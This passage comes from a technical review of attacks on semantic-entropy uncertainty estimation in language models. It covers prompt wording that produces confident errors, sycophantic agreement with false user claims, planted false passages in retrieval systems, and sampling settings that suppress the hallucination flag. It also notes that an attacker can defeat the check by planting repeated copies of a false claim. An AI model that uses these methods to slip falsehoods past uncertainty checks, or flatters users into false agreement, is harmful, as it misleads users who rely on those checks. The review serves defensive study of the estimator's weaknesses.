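### Where semantic entropy falls in that result

Bakman and colleagues class semantic entropy with the probability-based estimators, the family that did worst. Their reason is the formula they used, the plain average from the 2023 paper:

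SE = −(1/|C|) Σ ln P(c)

The sum runs over the clusters, and |C| is their number. Discrete semantic entropy was not among the 19 estimators.

The difference matters because the same manipulation can move the versions in opposite directions. If five samples split four to one and the normalised cluster probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, the 2023 formula gives 0.92. Now suppose an instruction makes the model's favoured wording more probable without changing any of the five texts, so that the cluster probabilities become 0.95 and 0.05.

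| Version of semantic entropy | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of negative logs (2023) | 0.92 | 1.52 |
| Weighted by cluster probability (Nature) | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Discrete (counts of samples) | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The 2023 version rises because the rare cluster's logarithm counts as much as the common one's. The drop for the probability-based family is therefore weak evidence of how the other two versions would have changed under the instruction.

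Self-Detection is the method in the experiment most similar to discrete semantic entropy, since it is agreement-based and calculates entropy from cluster counts. But it takes its answers from five paraphrases of the question, so its results would not settle the matter either. There is indirect reason to expect discrete semantic entropy to resist better than the 2023 version, because it uses the same inputs as the estimators that held up. That reasoning fails if the instruction changes the sampled answers themselves, as in the 8/2 example above.

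### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) used more innocent wording than Bakman and colleagues, who chose their instructions to cause problems. They searched for cases in which a model reliably answers a question correctly in one setting but gives a wrong answer with high certainty in another. They call these cases CHOKE, for "Certain Hallucinations Overriding Known Evidence".

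The procedure has three steps. The first checks whether the model knows the answer to a question. The model sees three worked examples and answers the question six times, once by always taking the most probable token and five times at temperature 0.5. The question counts as known if the answers match the reference answer exactly.

The second step changes the setting. In the Child version, the user describes a big school project and asks for help with the hard parts. In the Alice-Bob version, two students sit a difficult test that requires only half marks to pass, and the text contains deliberate misspellings. Both versions include one worked example, and neither mentions the subject of the question. If the model's most probable answer is now wrong, the case goes on to the third step.

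That step measures certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable first tokens, and semantic entropy over ten samples at temperature 1, again with the 2023 formula. For each measure, the researchers used equal numbers of right and wrong answers to find the cut-off that least often counted a wrong answer as certain or a right answer as uncertain. Wrong answers are rare among known questions, so a cut-off based on the natural mix would have counted more of them as certain.

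Even with this favourable cut-off, between 10 and 40 percent of the wrong answers counted as certain, depending on the model, setting and measure. In a check on Mistral-7B, lowering the sampling temperature for semantic entropy from 1 to 0.5 increased the number of wrong answers that counted as certain.

Any imperfect measure misses some errors, so those percentages alone don't show that the errors form a distinct group. Simhi and colleagues therefore compared the Child and Alice-Bob settings. If the certain errors were accidents of a noisy measure, they should occur on different questions in the two settings. Under semantic entropy, the overlap (questions in both sets as a share of questions in either) ranged from 7 to 27 percent across models and question sets. Same-sized random subsets of the wrong answers overlapped by 3 to 11 percent. Models seem to make confident errors on some questions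 across different wordings.

*HACK*, a follow-up by Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), used plainer prompts, including 56 "realistic" ones such as ordinary requests for help and carefully engineered instructions to answer accurately. Three base models got 3.7 to 13.9 percent of the questions they knew the answers to wrong. Prompts that only asked for truthful answers led to error rates of 4.0 to 11.9 percent, as high as some of the other prompts. After one of the truthfulness prompts, Mistral-7B placed the Java Trench in the Pacific instead of the Indian Ocean.

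The next table gives the share of these errors that counted as certain under the realistic prompts, averaged over seven groups of prompts.

| Model | TriviaQA, semantic entropy | TriviaQA, first-token probability | Natural Questions, semantic entropy | Natural Questions, first-token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (base) | 11.2% | 17.6% | 20.0% | 39.6% |
| Mistral-7B (instruction-tuned) | 22.8% | 22.4% | 31.2% | 28.7% |
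| Llama-3.1-8B (instruction-tuned) | 14.9% | 27.4% | 19.7% | 30.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B (instruction-tuned) | 20.7% | 24.8% | 24.0% | 28.7% |

Semantic entropy missed fewer confident errors than first-token probability on three of the four models, and about as many or slightly more on the tuned Mistral. Tuning roughly doubled the share of confident errors for Mistral on TriviaQA, from 11.2 to 22.8 percent, which is consistent with answers becoming less varied after post-training.

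Confident errors were rare in absolute terms. Mistral's base version got about 5 percent of its known trivia questions wrong under the realistic prompts, and 11 percent of those errors counted as certain, so it made a confident error on roughly one known question in 180. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, the rate was about one in 55. But nobody tuned these prompts to cause errors, and in *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues found that the questions the same model got wrong in any two settings overlapped by only 29 to 47 percent. An attacker who could try several wordings for one target question would probably succeed more often than these averages suggest.

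Some of the apparent errors may not be errors. The paper on CHOKE gives six examples of confident wrong answers. In one, the question is what measures the number of different species in an area, and Gemma's answer changes from "biodiversity" to "species richness", which is the ecological term for that measure. In another, the question is who played the mother in *Lost in Space*, and the answer changes from June Lockhart, who played her in the 1960s series, to Molly Parker, who played her in the 2018 remake. A manual check in *HACK* was more reassuring, since only one of 40 supposed errors was essentially correct.

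The knowledge test included three worked examples, but the altered settings included only one, so some of the damage may come from the missing examples rather than the added words.

There is better evidence that the models did know the answers. *HACK* added a fixed vector, calculated from the average difference between right and wrong answers, to the model's internal activations. This adds no outside facts, so it can only recover what the model already holds. On trivia, it corrected 13 to 21 percent of errors on known questions but only 5 to 7 percent of errors on questions the model had failed in all six attempts.

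*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. In instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters, 16 to 47 percent of wrong answers occurred when the correct answer had substantial probability, and this share rose with model size. Repeated sampling has a good chance of catching these errors, because some samples should contain the correct answer. Wording that concentrates the model's probability on the wrong answer would remove this disagreement between samples.

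### Agreement under social pressure

Many assistants tend to agree with their users, a habit researchers call sycophancy. A user who insists on a falsehood might therefore get the same false confirmation in every sample. *Yes-Man*, an anonymous paper, tested this with 30 prompts that combine a plain factual error with pressure to agree. In one, a self-described chief surgeon asks the model to confirm that the heart has three chambers. In another, an anxious user asks it to accept that 2 + 2 = 5.

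Two instruction-tuned Gemma-3 models, with 12 and 27 billion parameters, answered each prompt five times under two system prompts. One described a submissive, agreeable assistant, and the other described an objective truth-seeker that corrects false premises. Under the truth-seeking system prompt, both models mainly rejected the false claim on all 30 prompts. Under the agreeable one, the smaller model endorsed the claim with a probability of about 0.93 and the larger model with about 0.70. Most of the remaining answers offered comfort without taking a position.

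Semantic entropy barely changed. For the smaller model, it was 0 for 28 of the 30 prompts when the model corrected the user and for all 30 when it was agreeable. For the larger model, the counts were 29 and 24. The highest value in any condition was 0.67 nats (0.97 bits), which corresponds to a three-to-two split and is still below the 0.7 threshold from the earlier example. When the answers formed more than one cluster, they nearly always took the same side on the facts and differed in phrasing or emphasis.

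With a much stricter threshold of 0.1, the paper reports that semantic entropy detected none of the smaller model's errors and 20 percent of the larger model's. The 20 percent figure is doubtful because the precision and accuracy reported with it only make sense if all 30 prompts count as false agreement, although the larger model endorsed the claim only about 70 percent of the time.

Several choices in the set-up favour uniform answers. *Yes-Man* caps answers at 20 tokens, which leaves little room for them to differ, samples at temperature 0.7, and groups answers by the similarity of their sentence embeddings instead of with an entailment model. The agreeable system prompt is extreme, as the paper acknowledges, and the experiment covers only 30 English prompts on one model family. *Yes-Man* also proposes a rival detector, which asks the question again under the truth-seeking prompt and flags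 any answer that flips from agreement to correction. It catches every sycophantic error, but this is guaranteed because the paper defines a sycophantic error as exactly such a flip.

*PARROT* (Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, 2025) is a larger benchmark that covers many more models but doesn't sample repeatedly. It tests 22 models on 1,302 multiple-choice questions in 13 subjects. Each model answers every question twice at temperature 0, once on its own and once with a sentence in which a supposed expert in the field says a particular wrong option is correct. It measures confidence by the probabilities of the option letters.

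| Model | Chose the expert's wrong option | Accuracy, plain → with expert | Change in confidence in the wrong option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 94% | 44% → 4% | +0.65 |
| GPT-4 | 80% | 72% → 18% | +0.69 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 18% | 65% → 61% | +0.06 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 78% → 76% | +0.02 |

GPT-4's average confidence was higher in the false answers it adopted (0.95) than in its correct ones (0.87). If each of ten samples chose a false answer with probability 0.95, at least eight would match 99 percent of the time, and the answer would pass the 0.7 threshold. This calculation is only a rough guide because Celebi and colleagues rescaled the probabilities, by a factor that ranged from 1 to 5 across the models. For the same reason, the sizes of the confidence shifts can't safely be compared between models with different factors.

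Newer models resisted much better. GPT-5 chose the expert's option 4 percent of the time, and its accuracy did not fall. A bare claim of expertise will probably affect current models much less than the GPT-4 figures suggest, although the benchmark did not test repeated pressure over several turns. Resistance also varied by subject. GPT-5 followed the expert on 9 percent of the questions about obscure world facts but on none in elementary mathematics.

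### Does a changed prompt attack the estimator?

One can object that none of these prompts attacks an estimator. Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to a given input vary in meaning, and that variation should change when the input does. A reasonable reader would give some weight to a physician's testimony that option B is correct.

The objection is right about the arithmetic, and it is a serious one for the experiments on social pressure. The sentence in *PARROT* is a kind of evidence, even though it is false. In *Yes-Man*, users explicitly ask for agreement, so "you are right" may be more compliance with that request than an answer to a factual question.

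It is much weaker against the confident instruction and the school project. Neither bears on which ocean contains the Java Trench, so the samples have no new evidence to reflect. Users also consult the score to judge whether an answer is correct, and Bakman and colleagues define robustness with this use in mind. Their definition considers only changes that leave the correct answer the same, and requires an estimator to perform about as well after them as before. A drop in PRR is a failure by that standard, whether the model or the formula causes it.

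Changes in presentation and changes in evidence need separate tests, because an estimator that always returned the same number would be perfectly stable but useless. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) tests whether its own uncertainty estimates stay stable when only the presentation changes, and whether they respond when the evidence changes. The method did well on the second test, where omitting evidence made its estimates worse and contradictory evidence moved them in the right direction. The paper does not claim that its method is stable under every prompt.

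The fix depends on the cause. Switching to discrete semantic entropy removes the effect of an instruction that changes only token probabilities, but it won't help if the instruction changes the answers themselves, as in the CHOKE cases. An operator could look for those cases by asking the question again without the added words. By construction, the model answered each of these questions correctly under a plain prompt, so its answer should change.

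## Retrieved documents and false statements placed in the context

A relevant document often should change a model's answer about a cancer drug, whereas an instruction to sound confident should not. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems search a collection of documents and put the best matches into the model's input in order to change its answers. Asking the question again without the added text is therefore less informative for documents than for instructions. If the answer changes, the document may have corrected the model or misled it, and an uncertainty score does not show which.

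### How one passage reaches every sample

Outsiders need little access to get text into a model's input. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks on RAG systems. In some, the attacker cannot see inside the search software or the model, and writes natural-looking false documents that the search is likely to return. Other planted documents are retrieved only when a query contains a trigger phrase, so an operator who tests the system with ordinary questions will see normal uncertainty scores.

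Su, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured how highly search models rank planted false passages. For each question, they had a language model write five passages supporting the same wrong answer, and added them to collections of 2.7 and 5.2 million Wikipedia passages. Across five search models, a planted passage ranked first for 47 to 88 percent of the queries from Natural Questions, and for 83 to 98 percent of those from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. One query asked how many episodes the fourth season of *Chicago Fire* has. The correct answer is 23, but four of the five planted passages, which gave 24, ranked in the top ten. The highest-ranked genuine passage was a note about television ratings.

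A system that searches once and then samples ten times draws every sample with the same results in view. Let Y be the answer and D the retrieved text. The uncertainty about the answer splits as follows:

H(Y) = H(Y | D) + I(Y; D)

H(Y | D) is the average entropy of the answer once the documents are fixed. I(Y; D), the mutual information, measures how much the answer depends on which documents the search returns. Ten samples drawn after one search estimate the entropy for that set of documents, but not I(Y; D). Suppose half of the plausible search results lead the model to answer KRAS G12C every time and the other half lead it to answer G12D every time. The entropy estimated after any one search is then 0, although the two answers are equally likely across searches and the total entropy is 0.69 nats.

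### A false passage and the 7/2/1 split

In the sotorasib example, the model answers G12D (wrong) seven times in ten, G12C (right) twice and EGFR once. Suppose the search returns a forged passage stating that sotorasib targets G12D. For simplicity, assume that each sample follows the passage with probability f and otherwise comes from the model's memory. The share of G12D then rises to f + 0.7(1 − f), while the shares of G12C and EGFR fall to 0.2(1 − f) and 0.1(1 − f).

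The table gives the resulting entropy for this model and for one that usually knows the answer. All the numbers are invented and use expected shares. The shares in ten real samples would vary around these.

| Chance that a sample follows the passage | Memory: G12D 0.7, G12C 0.2, EGFR 0.1 | Memory: G12C 0.9, EGFR 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
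| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.36 |

When the passage repeats a mistake the model already tends to make, the entropy only falls. A passage that sways little more than one sample in five is enough to bring the wrong answer's entropy below the 0.7 threshold.

When the passage contradicts an answer the model would otherwise get right, entropy rises and then falls as f increases. For f between about 0.15 and 0.47, the right answer is still the most common, but the system flags it, which is false doubt. Between about 0.47 and 0.7, the wrong answer is the most common, and the system correctly flags it. Above about 0.7, the system accepts the wrong answer. The same forged passage can therefore cause false doubt in one model and false certainty in another, depending on how strongly it influences each model.

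Without the few EGFR samples, there would be only two conflicting answers, and a two-way split never reaches the threshold, even when the document and the model's memory are evenly matched.

A conflict between the passage and the model's memory should therefore make the sampled answers more varied when the two influence the model about equally, and less varied when either one dominates. The most complete measurements of how strongly documents influence real models come from documents that nobody had tampered with.

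### Five axioms for uncertainty after retrieval

Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, propose five axioms for how a good uncertainty score should change when a model is given retrieved documents. The axioms compare the model's answer without documents to its answer with them. They tested the axioms on Llama-2-7B-chat and Mistral-7B, using about 3,000 questions from each of Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA, a set of questions about lesser-known people and things. The documents came from three ordinary search methods, with a known relevant passage and a randomly chosen one for comparison.

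The last column below shows Llama-2's average semantic entropy on Natural Questions before and after it received documents. The first four rows are for documents found by keyword search, and the last is for a random passage.

| Answer after the documents arrive | What the documents do | Score should | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still right | Support it | fall | 4.66 → 3.93 |
| Still wrong | Contradict it | rise | 5.63 → 4.99 |
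| Changes from wrong to right | Support the new answer | fall | 5.61 → 3.59 |
| Changes from right to wrong | Contradict the new answer | rise | 4.90 → 4.46 |
| Unchanged | Have nothing to do with it | stay about the same | 5.25 → 5.47 |

With keyword search the score fell in every row, which was the correct direction only where the answer ended up right. The change from right to wrong is the closest match to a successful attack. Soudani and colleagues also ran a version in which an entailment model, instead of the reference answers, decided whether the documents supported each answer. In that version the score fell more for answers that changed from right to wrong, from 5.476 to 4.683. The figures based on reference answers are safer because the entailment model's mistakes don't affect them.

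The drop does not always occur. For answers that turned wrong, the score fell from 4.15 to 3.55 on PopQA but rose from 4.16 to 4.31 on TriviaQA. The TriviaQA rise was not statistically significant, though a similar rise for Mistral was. Results also varied from case to case. When a neural search model supplied the documents, Llama-2's semantic entropy rose, as it should, in 36 percent of the right-to-wrong cases on Natural Questions, 55 percent on TriviaQA and 29 percent on PopQA.

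These scores exceed 2.30, the maximum for discrete semantic entropy with ten samples, because Soudani and colleagues used the 2023 formula with cluster probabilities that do not add up to one. Such a score falls whenever the model's answers become more probable, even if they vary as much as before. Also, only the prompt with documents limited answers to ten tokens, and that limit alone could make them shorter and more alike.

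Another of their measures helps separate these effects. It compares the similarity of the sampled texts without using token probabilities, and it behaves like a count of distinct meanings, from 1 if all ten samples agree to 10 if none do. For answers that turned from right to wrong after keyword search, Llama-2's average fell from 2.26 to 1.58 on Natural Questions and from 2.59 to 1.45 on PopQA. The drop on TriviaQA, from 2.09 to 1.91, was not significant. So on two of the three question sets, the samples agreed more after the model switched to a wrong answer, and discrete semantic entropy would probably have fallen too. The ten-token limit may explain some of this, but it also applied to TriviaQA, where agreement barely changed.

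Even an irrelevant document can have this effect. When Mistral answered PopQA questions with one in the context, the number of distinct meanings among its answers fell from 4.18 to 1.08, so nearly all of them agreed. The model may have kept answering that the document lacked the information, in which case the agreement is real but doesn't indicate whether a factual answer is correct.

### When the document itself is false

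All five axioms depend on the documents being correct and consistent with one another. A forged passage breaks that assumption, and the axioms then give the wrong result. Suppose the model correctly answers G12C from memory, then switches to G12D after reading the forgery. Because the passage contradicts the old answer and supports the new one, a program that has only the text will classify this as a change from wrong to right, for which the axioms require the uncertainty score to fall.

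This matters because Soudani and colleagues turned the axioms into a correction for existing scores. Their formula multiplies the uncertainty by a factor that depends on how well the documents support the answer:

corrected score = score × (1.20 − 0.05·E − 0.05·R₁ − 0.90·R₂)

E measures how closely the answers with and without documents match. R₁ measures how well the documents support the answer given without them, and R₂ measures how well they support the answer given with them. All three run from 0 to 1, and a fact-checking model can provide R₁ and R₂. With ordinary documents, the correction raised the AUROC of Llama-2's semantic entropy from 0.67 to 0.76 on Natural Questions, from 0.73 to 0.80 on TriviaQA and from 0.64 to 0.72 on PopQA.

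When a retrieved document is forged, the published coefficients lower the entropy score of a wrong answer that follows it and raise the score of a right answer that contradicts it. If the model adopts the forged answer, E and R₁ are near 0 and R₂ is near 1, so the factor is 0.30. If the model keeps the right answer, E is 1 and R₁ and R₂ are near 0, so the factor is 1.15. A wrong answer with an entropy of 0.33 would drop to 0.10, while a right answer at 0.65 would climb to 0.75 and cross the threshold. These figures are calculated from the formula, not measured in an attack. Any score that treats agreement with the retrieved text as a sign of truth has the same weakness, unless the system also checks which passage drove the answer and whether that passage is trustworthy.

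### Passages written to mislead

*Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (Zhou, Medina and Chawla, AAAI 2026) tested models on false passages. For 2,000 questions from HotpotQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions, GPT-4.1 mini wrote plausible passages that pointed to a wrong answer. Three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and the Arabic-centred Fanar) then answered each question 15 times with no passage, with a correct one and with a misleading one.

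The share of correct answers among the 15 was usually close to 1 with a correct passage and close to 0 with a misleading one, and it was more spread out with no passage. Zhou and colleagues counted correct answers without grouping the answers by meaning, so their counts don't show whether the wrong answers agreed with each other. Most of the wrong answers to a question probably did agree, because each misleading passage steered the model to a particular falsehood.

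They then looked at questions that a model got mostly right on its own and mostly wrong with the misleading passage. With the passage, the uncertainty distributions became narrower and stayed low for all three models, most of all for Gemma 3, even though the passage contradicted the answer the model usually gave without it.

The measure behind this result is not semantic entropy. It comes from the raw scores, called logits, that a model assigns to its K highest-scoring tokens before converting them into probabilities:

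EU = K / Σ (aₖ + 1)

Here aₖ is the logit of the k-th token, so higher logits mean lower uncertainty. Zhou and colleagues plotted the average over the most confident tokens in each answer. Adding the same positive amount to every logit lowers EU but doesn't change the model's probabilities, and hence doesn't change its sampled answers. A longer prompt might shift the logits this way without making the model more likely to give the same answer each time it is sampled. The correctness counts are therefore better evidence about sampling-based estimators.

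The models had also been instructed to answer only with facts from the sources and to admit it if the sources were insufficient, according to the longer version of *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (Zhou et al., 2025). Zhou and colleagues adapted these instructions from Microsoft's documentation for building RAG systems, so deployed products may well use something similar. In the simple model above, such an instruction pushes f towards 1 for true and false passages alike. It keeps a model from inventing facts, but it also removes the disagreement that would reveal a false passage.

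The paper's experiments don't settle whether models can catch these errors by judging their own answers, as its title suggests they might. The paper compared detectors on different questions, from TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and mathematics, which the models answered from memory. Asking a model whether its own answer was true gave an AUROC between 0.53 and 0.78, and the best type of classifier on the models' internal states scored between 0.70 and 0.83. These results don't show how well the detectors work when a false passage is in the context. A model that rereads the same passage while judging its answer will probably find the answer well supported.

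### Why inserted falsehoods sometimes raise uncertainty

By contrast, *Injecting Falsehoods* (Fastowski, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2025) reports that attacked answers have higher uncertainty, high enough to serve as a warning. The attacker in this study sits between the user and the model and adds text to the user's question.

One study tested seven models on questions from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Natural Questions, keeping for each model only the questions it had answered correctly without interference. One attack told the model to give a wrong answer. Another put a relevant but false statement before the question, for example that Angola gained independence from Spain. A third put an unrelated fact there. The three attacks led to wrong answers in about 55, 43 and 26 percent of cases, respectively.

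The uncertainty figures in the table are average entropies over the ten most probable tokens at each position, for four of the models on Natural Questions. The final column gives accuracy after the false statement is added to the context, on questions the model originally answered correctly.

| Model | No attack | Told to answer wrongly | False statement | Unrelated fact | Accuracy after false statement |
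|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.34 | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 54% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.34 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 42% |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 30% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.26 | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 29% |

Nearly all of the rise in entropy comes from the instruction to answer wrongly. In all four models, the false statement reduced accuracy more than the unrelated fact did but changed entropy less. For Phi-3.5-mini, it lowered entropy on all three question sets while making about seven in ten answers wrong.

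The likely reason is that the false statement names a specific wrong answer, while the instruction leaves the model to choose one. A model told to be wrong about Angola can choose Spain, France, Britain or any other country, so its probability spreads out, but after reading "Spain" it has one obvious candidate. Fastowski and colleagues ran every attack ten times but averaged the token scores instead of grouping the ten answers, so they did not measure semantic entropy. If they had, they would probably have found the samples scattered over many clusters under the instruction and gathered into one under the false statement. An attacker who wants a particular falsehood to pass unflagged would naturally name it anyway.

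The attacks may still be detectable. Fastowski and colleagues trained classifiers on three token-level scores (entropy, perplexity and average token probability) to tell attacked answers from untouched ones. Averaged over the models, the AUROC was 0.87 for the classifier that detected false statements and 0.95 for the one that detected the instruction. The three scores together evidently carry more information than the average of one. But each classifier was trained on examples of the attack it had to detect, and one trained on all the attacks together did worse. Fastowski and colleagues also expect that an attacker could adapt the added text to avoid spikes in uncertainty.

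### Saying "I don't know" less often

People often take a model's willingness to admit ignorance as a sign that it can be trusted. Su and colleagues measured this willingness with multiple-choice questions that offered a right answer, a wrong answer and "I don't know". They gave six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one passage per question. The passage was either a planted false one or an "untouched" one, the best genuine match from the collection, which often did not contain the answer.

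Under a neutral prompt, the models chose "I don't know" less often with the false passage than with the untouched one in 14 of 18 combinations of model and question set. On HotpotQA, for example, GPT-4 chose it for 10 percent of questions with false passages and 33 percent with untouched ones. Two of the four exceptions look like errors in the published table. The table lists an abstention rate of 3 percent for GPT-4 on Natural Questions with untouched passages, but the precision and recall given elsewhere in the paper imply about 36 percent. For GPT-4o, the table lists 1 percent, but the precision and recall imply 12 percent.

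The prompt explains part of the pattern, because it told the models to choose "I don't know" if they could not find the answer. A model can notice when genuine text lacks an answer, but a false passage contains one, so the instruction gives the model no reason to abstain. The same difference should affect repeated sampling. Samples may vary when the retrieved text doesn't answer the question, because the model relies on memory, but they can agree on a wrong answer that the text supplies. Su and colleagues did not sample repeatedly, so this effect on sampling remains an inference.

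One experiment used a sceptical prompt that allowed the model to reject a misleading passage and rely on its own judgement. With one false passage per question on Natural Questions, the prompt raised GPT-4's accuracy from 33 to 79 percent but lowered GPT-3.5's from 48 to 37 percent. Both models stopped choosing "I don't know", so GPT-3.5 gave a definite answer to every question and got most of them wrong. An operator who judged the prompt only by how rarely the models expressed doubt would have seen the same improvement in both.

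### Using the same lever as a test

Text that names an answer should change a model's answer probabilities less when the model already has solid knowledge. Suppose each mention of a candidate answer multiplies the model's odds for that answer by five (an invented figure). A model that starts with a probability of 0.2 for G12D would reach 0.56 after one mention and 0.86 after two. A model that starts at 0.001 would reach only 0.02 after two mentions and 0.11 after three.

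This suggests that an operator could repeat a candidate answer in the prompt a few times and measure how far the model's probability for it shifts. A large shift indicates that the model has little knowledge about the question. A small shift indicates that its answer is stable, but the answer may still be wrong, because repetition would shift a self-consistent error as little as it shifts a well-known fact.

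The check would have to use the question without the retrieved documents, because planted passages already act as repetitions. In experiments by Su and colleagues, models' scores fell steadily as the number of false passages among ten rose from one to five. Adding more genuine passages around a single false one hardly improved the scores. The researchers suspect that the number of false passages matters more than their proportion. If so, an attacker can overcome a model's knowledge by planting more copies of the same claim, and retrieving more documents is a poor defence.

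## Temperature, number of samples and threshold

Someone who plants a document still has to get the search software to retrieve it. Whoever runs the sampling software can manipulate the estimate more directly by changing the temperature, which controls how varied the samples are, the number of samples compared, or the threshold for flagging a score. Hosting companies and developers who call a model through an API choose these settings, while some operators leave the defaults in place without looking at them. The answer shown to the user is drawn separately from the ten samples used for scoring, so changing the settings for those ten changes the score but not the answer.

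In the experiments below, researchers changed settings to learn which worked best or to make models faster, not to manipulate uncertainty estimates. This matters less than it would for prompts, because a temperature of 0.3 has the same effect whoever sets it. But a hostile operator could choose more extreme values than the researchers tried.

### What temperature does to the probabilities

Before each step, the model gives every token i in its vocabulary a logit, zᵢ. At temperature T, the software draws token i with probability

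pᵢ(T) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T)

The sum runs over the vocabulary. Raising each original probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to one gives the same distribution. If a model chooses between two one-token answers with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, the odds are 1.5 to 1 at temperature 1. They are 1.5², or 2.25 to 1, at temperature 0.5, and 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, at temperature 0.1.

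The table gives the resulting entropy in nats for this pair and for the sotorasib example, treating each answer as a single token.

| Temperature | Two answers (0.6, 0.4) | Sotorasib (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.00 |

The entropy for the wrong sotorasib answer drops below the 0.7 threshold at a temperature of about 0.83. A developer might make a change that small just to get steadier prose. Raising the temperature can make the system flag a right answer. If the right answer has a probability of 0.8 and two other answers have 0.1 each, the entropy rises from 0.64 at temperature 1 to 0.76 at temperature 1.2, which is above the threshold.

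Lowering the temperature doesn't always lower semantic entropy at first, because temperature acts on tokens while semantic entropy groups answers by meaning. Suppose a wrong answer has one wording with probability 0.3, and the right answer has seven wordings with probability 0.1 each. At temperature 1, the right answer has a 0.7 share and the entropy is 0.61. At 0.5, the wrong answer's share is 0.56 and the entropy has risen to 0.69. At 0.25, the wrong answer's share is 0.92 and the entropy has fallen to 0.28. The entropy is now low because most samples agree on the wrong answer, which the model gave only 30% of the time at temperature 1.

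### Cutting off the rarer tokens

Top-p, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of the most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p, then rescales their probabilities. With the 0.6 and 0.4 pair, any p above 0.6 keeps both answers and leaves the entropy at 0.67. At 0.6 or below, only the first answer remains, so the entropy drops to 0 in one jump, whereas changing the temperature moves it gradually.

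In the sotorasib example, a top-p of 0.85 removes EGFR and lowers the entropy from 0.80 to 0.53. Once EGFR is removed, changing the temperature cannot get the answer flagged, because the entropy of two clusters is at most 0.693. Top-k, which keeps a fixed number of tokens, has the same effect at k = 2.

Most software applies temperature before top-p, so their effects combine. At temperature 0.6, the three sotorasib answers have probabilities of 0.86, 0.11 and 0.03. A top-p of 0.9 then removes the third, and the entropy of the remaining two is 0.35. Testoni and Calixto (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, chose a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9 for a study of medical questions because these values reflect how people typically run language models.

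### Why the best temperature differs between studies

Kuhn and colleagues ran the first temperature comparison for semantic entropy in 2023, using Meta's base model OPT-30B on TriviaQA. AUROC was highest at a temperature of 0.5. They attributed this to a trade-off in which higher temperatures make the samples more varied but less often correct. The later design generates the answer separately at temperature 0.1, so raising the sampling temperature no longer makes the answer less accurate.

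Song, Ji and colleagues (2025) measured semantic entropy at four temperatures on GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model. The AUROC of semantic entropy rose with temperature on both trivia and science questions. Their paper, *Inv-Entropy*, proposes a rival estimator.

| Temperature | TriviaQA | SciQ (science questions) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| 0.7 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
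| 1.4 | 0.73 | 0.77 |

The caption of the second set of results also names TriviaQA, but the text and matching figures elsewhere in the paper suggest it should be SciQ. Each value has a standard deviation of about 0.05, so the differences between neighbouring temperatures may be chance, but the rise between temperatures 0.3 and 1.4 is too large for that. In the paper's main comparison, semantic entropy scores 0.579 on TriviaQA, the same as its value at 0.3, the worst of the four temperatures, so its reported weakness on trivia is partly a result of the temperature setting.

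Ties probably explain most of the rise. At a low temperature, the samples agree on most questions whether the answer is right or wrong, so those questions all tie at a score of 0. Suppose the samples are unanimous for 70 percent of wrong answers and 90 percent of right ones. AUROC could then be at most 0.62, because tied pairs count as half and a unanimous wrong answer always looks more certain than a right answer whose samples disagree. If a higher temperature reduces those shares to 40 and 75 percent, the maximum rises to 0.75. The Mistral-7B check in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* fits this explanation, since more wrong answers counted as certain at temperature 0.5 than at 1.0.

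The two studies probably disagree because the models differ. OPT-30B has had no post-training, and its samples already varied a lot at moderate temperatures. In Kuhn and colleagues' main experiments, ten samples contained 3.9 distinct meanings on average when the model got a trivia question wrong and 1.9 when it got it right. GPT-3.5-Turbo has had post-training, which tends to narrow a model's answers, so it may need a higher temperature before its samples disagree. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

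Song and colleagues also found that raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.4 increased semantic entropy for 26 percent of TriviaQA questions, 28 percent of SciQ questions, 42 percent of MMLU questions and 78 percent of GSM8K problems. For the rest, it stayed the same or fell. They note that semantic entropy tends to take only a few distinct values, so many of these scores presumably did not change. An operator who raises or lowers the temperature is therefore likely to change the score on a minority of short factual questions, mainly the ones the score is meant to flag, where the model gives substantial probability to more than one answer.

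By contrast, the AUROC of stated confidence on TriviaQA fell from 0.70 at temperature 0.3 to 0.58 at 1.4, so no single temperature suited both kinds of estimate.

### A clinical study where temperature mattered little

Testoni and Calixto tested ten open models on 1,810 multiple-choice medical questions. They drew ten answers per question and calculated the entropy over the chosen options. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 made little difference to the models' accuracy ranking, or to how well semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers and matched actual accuracy.

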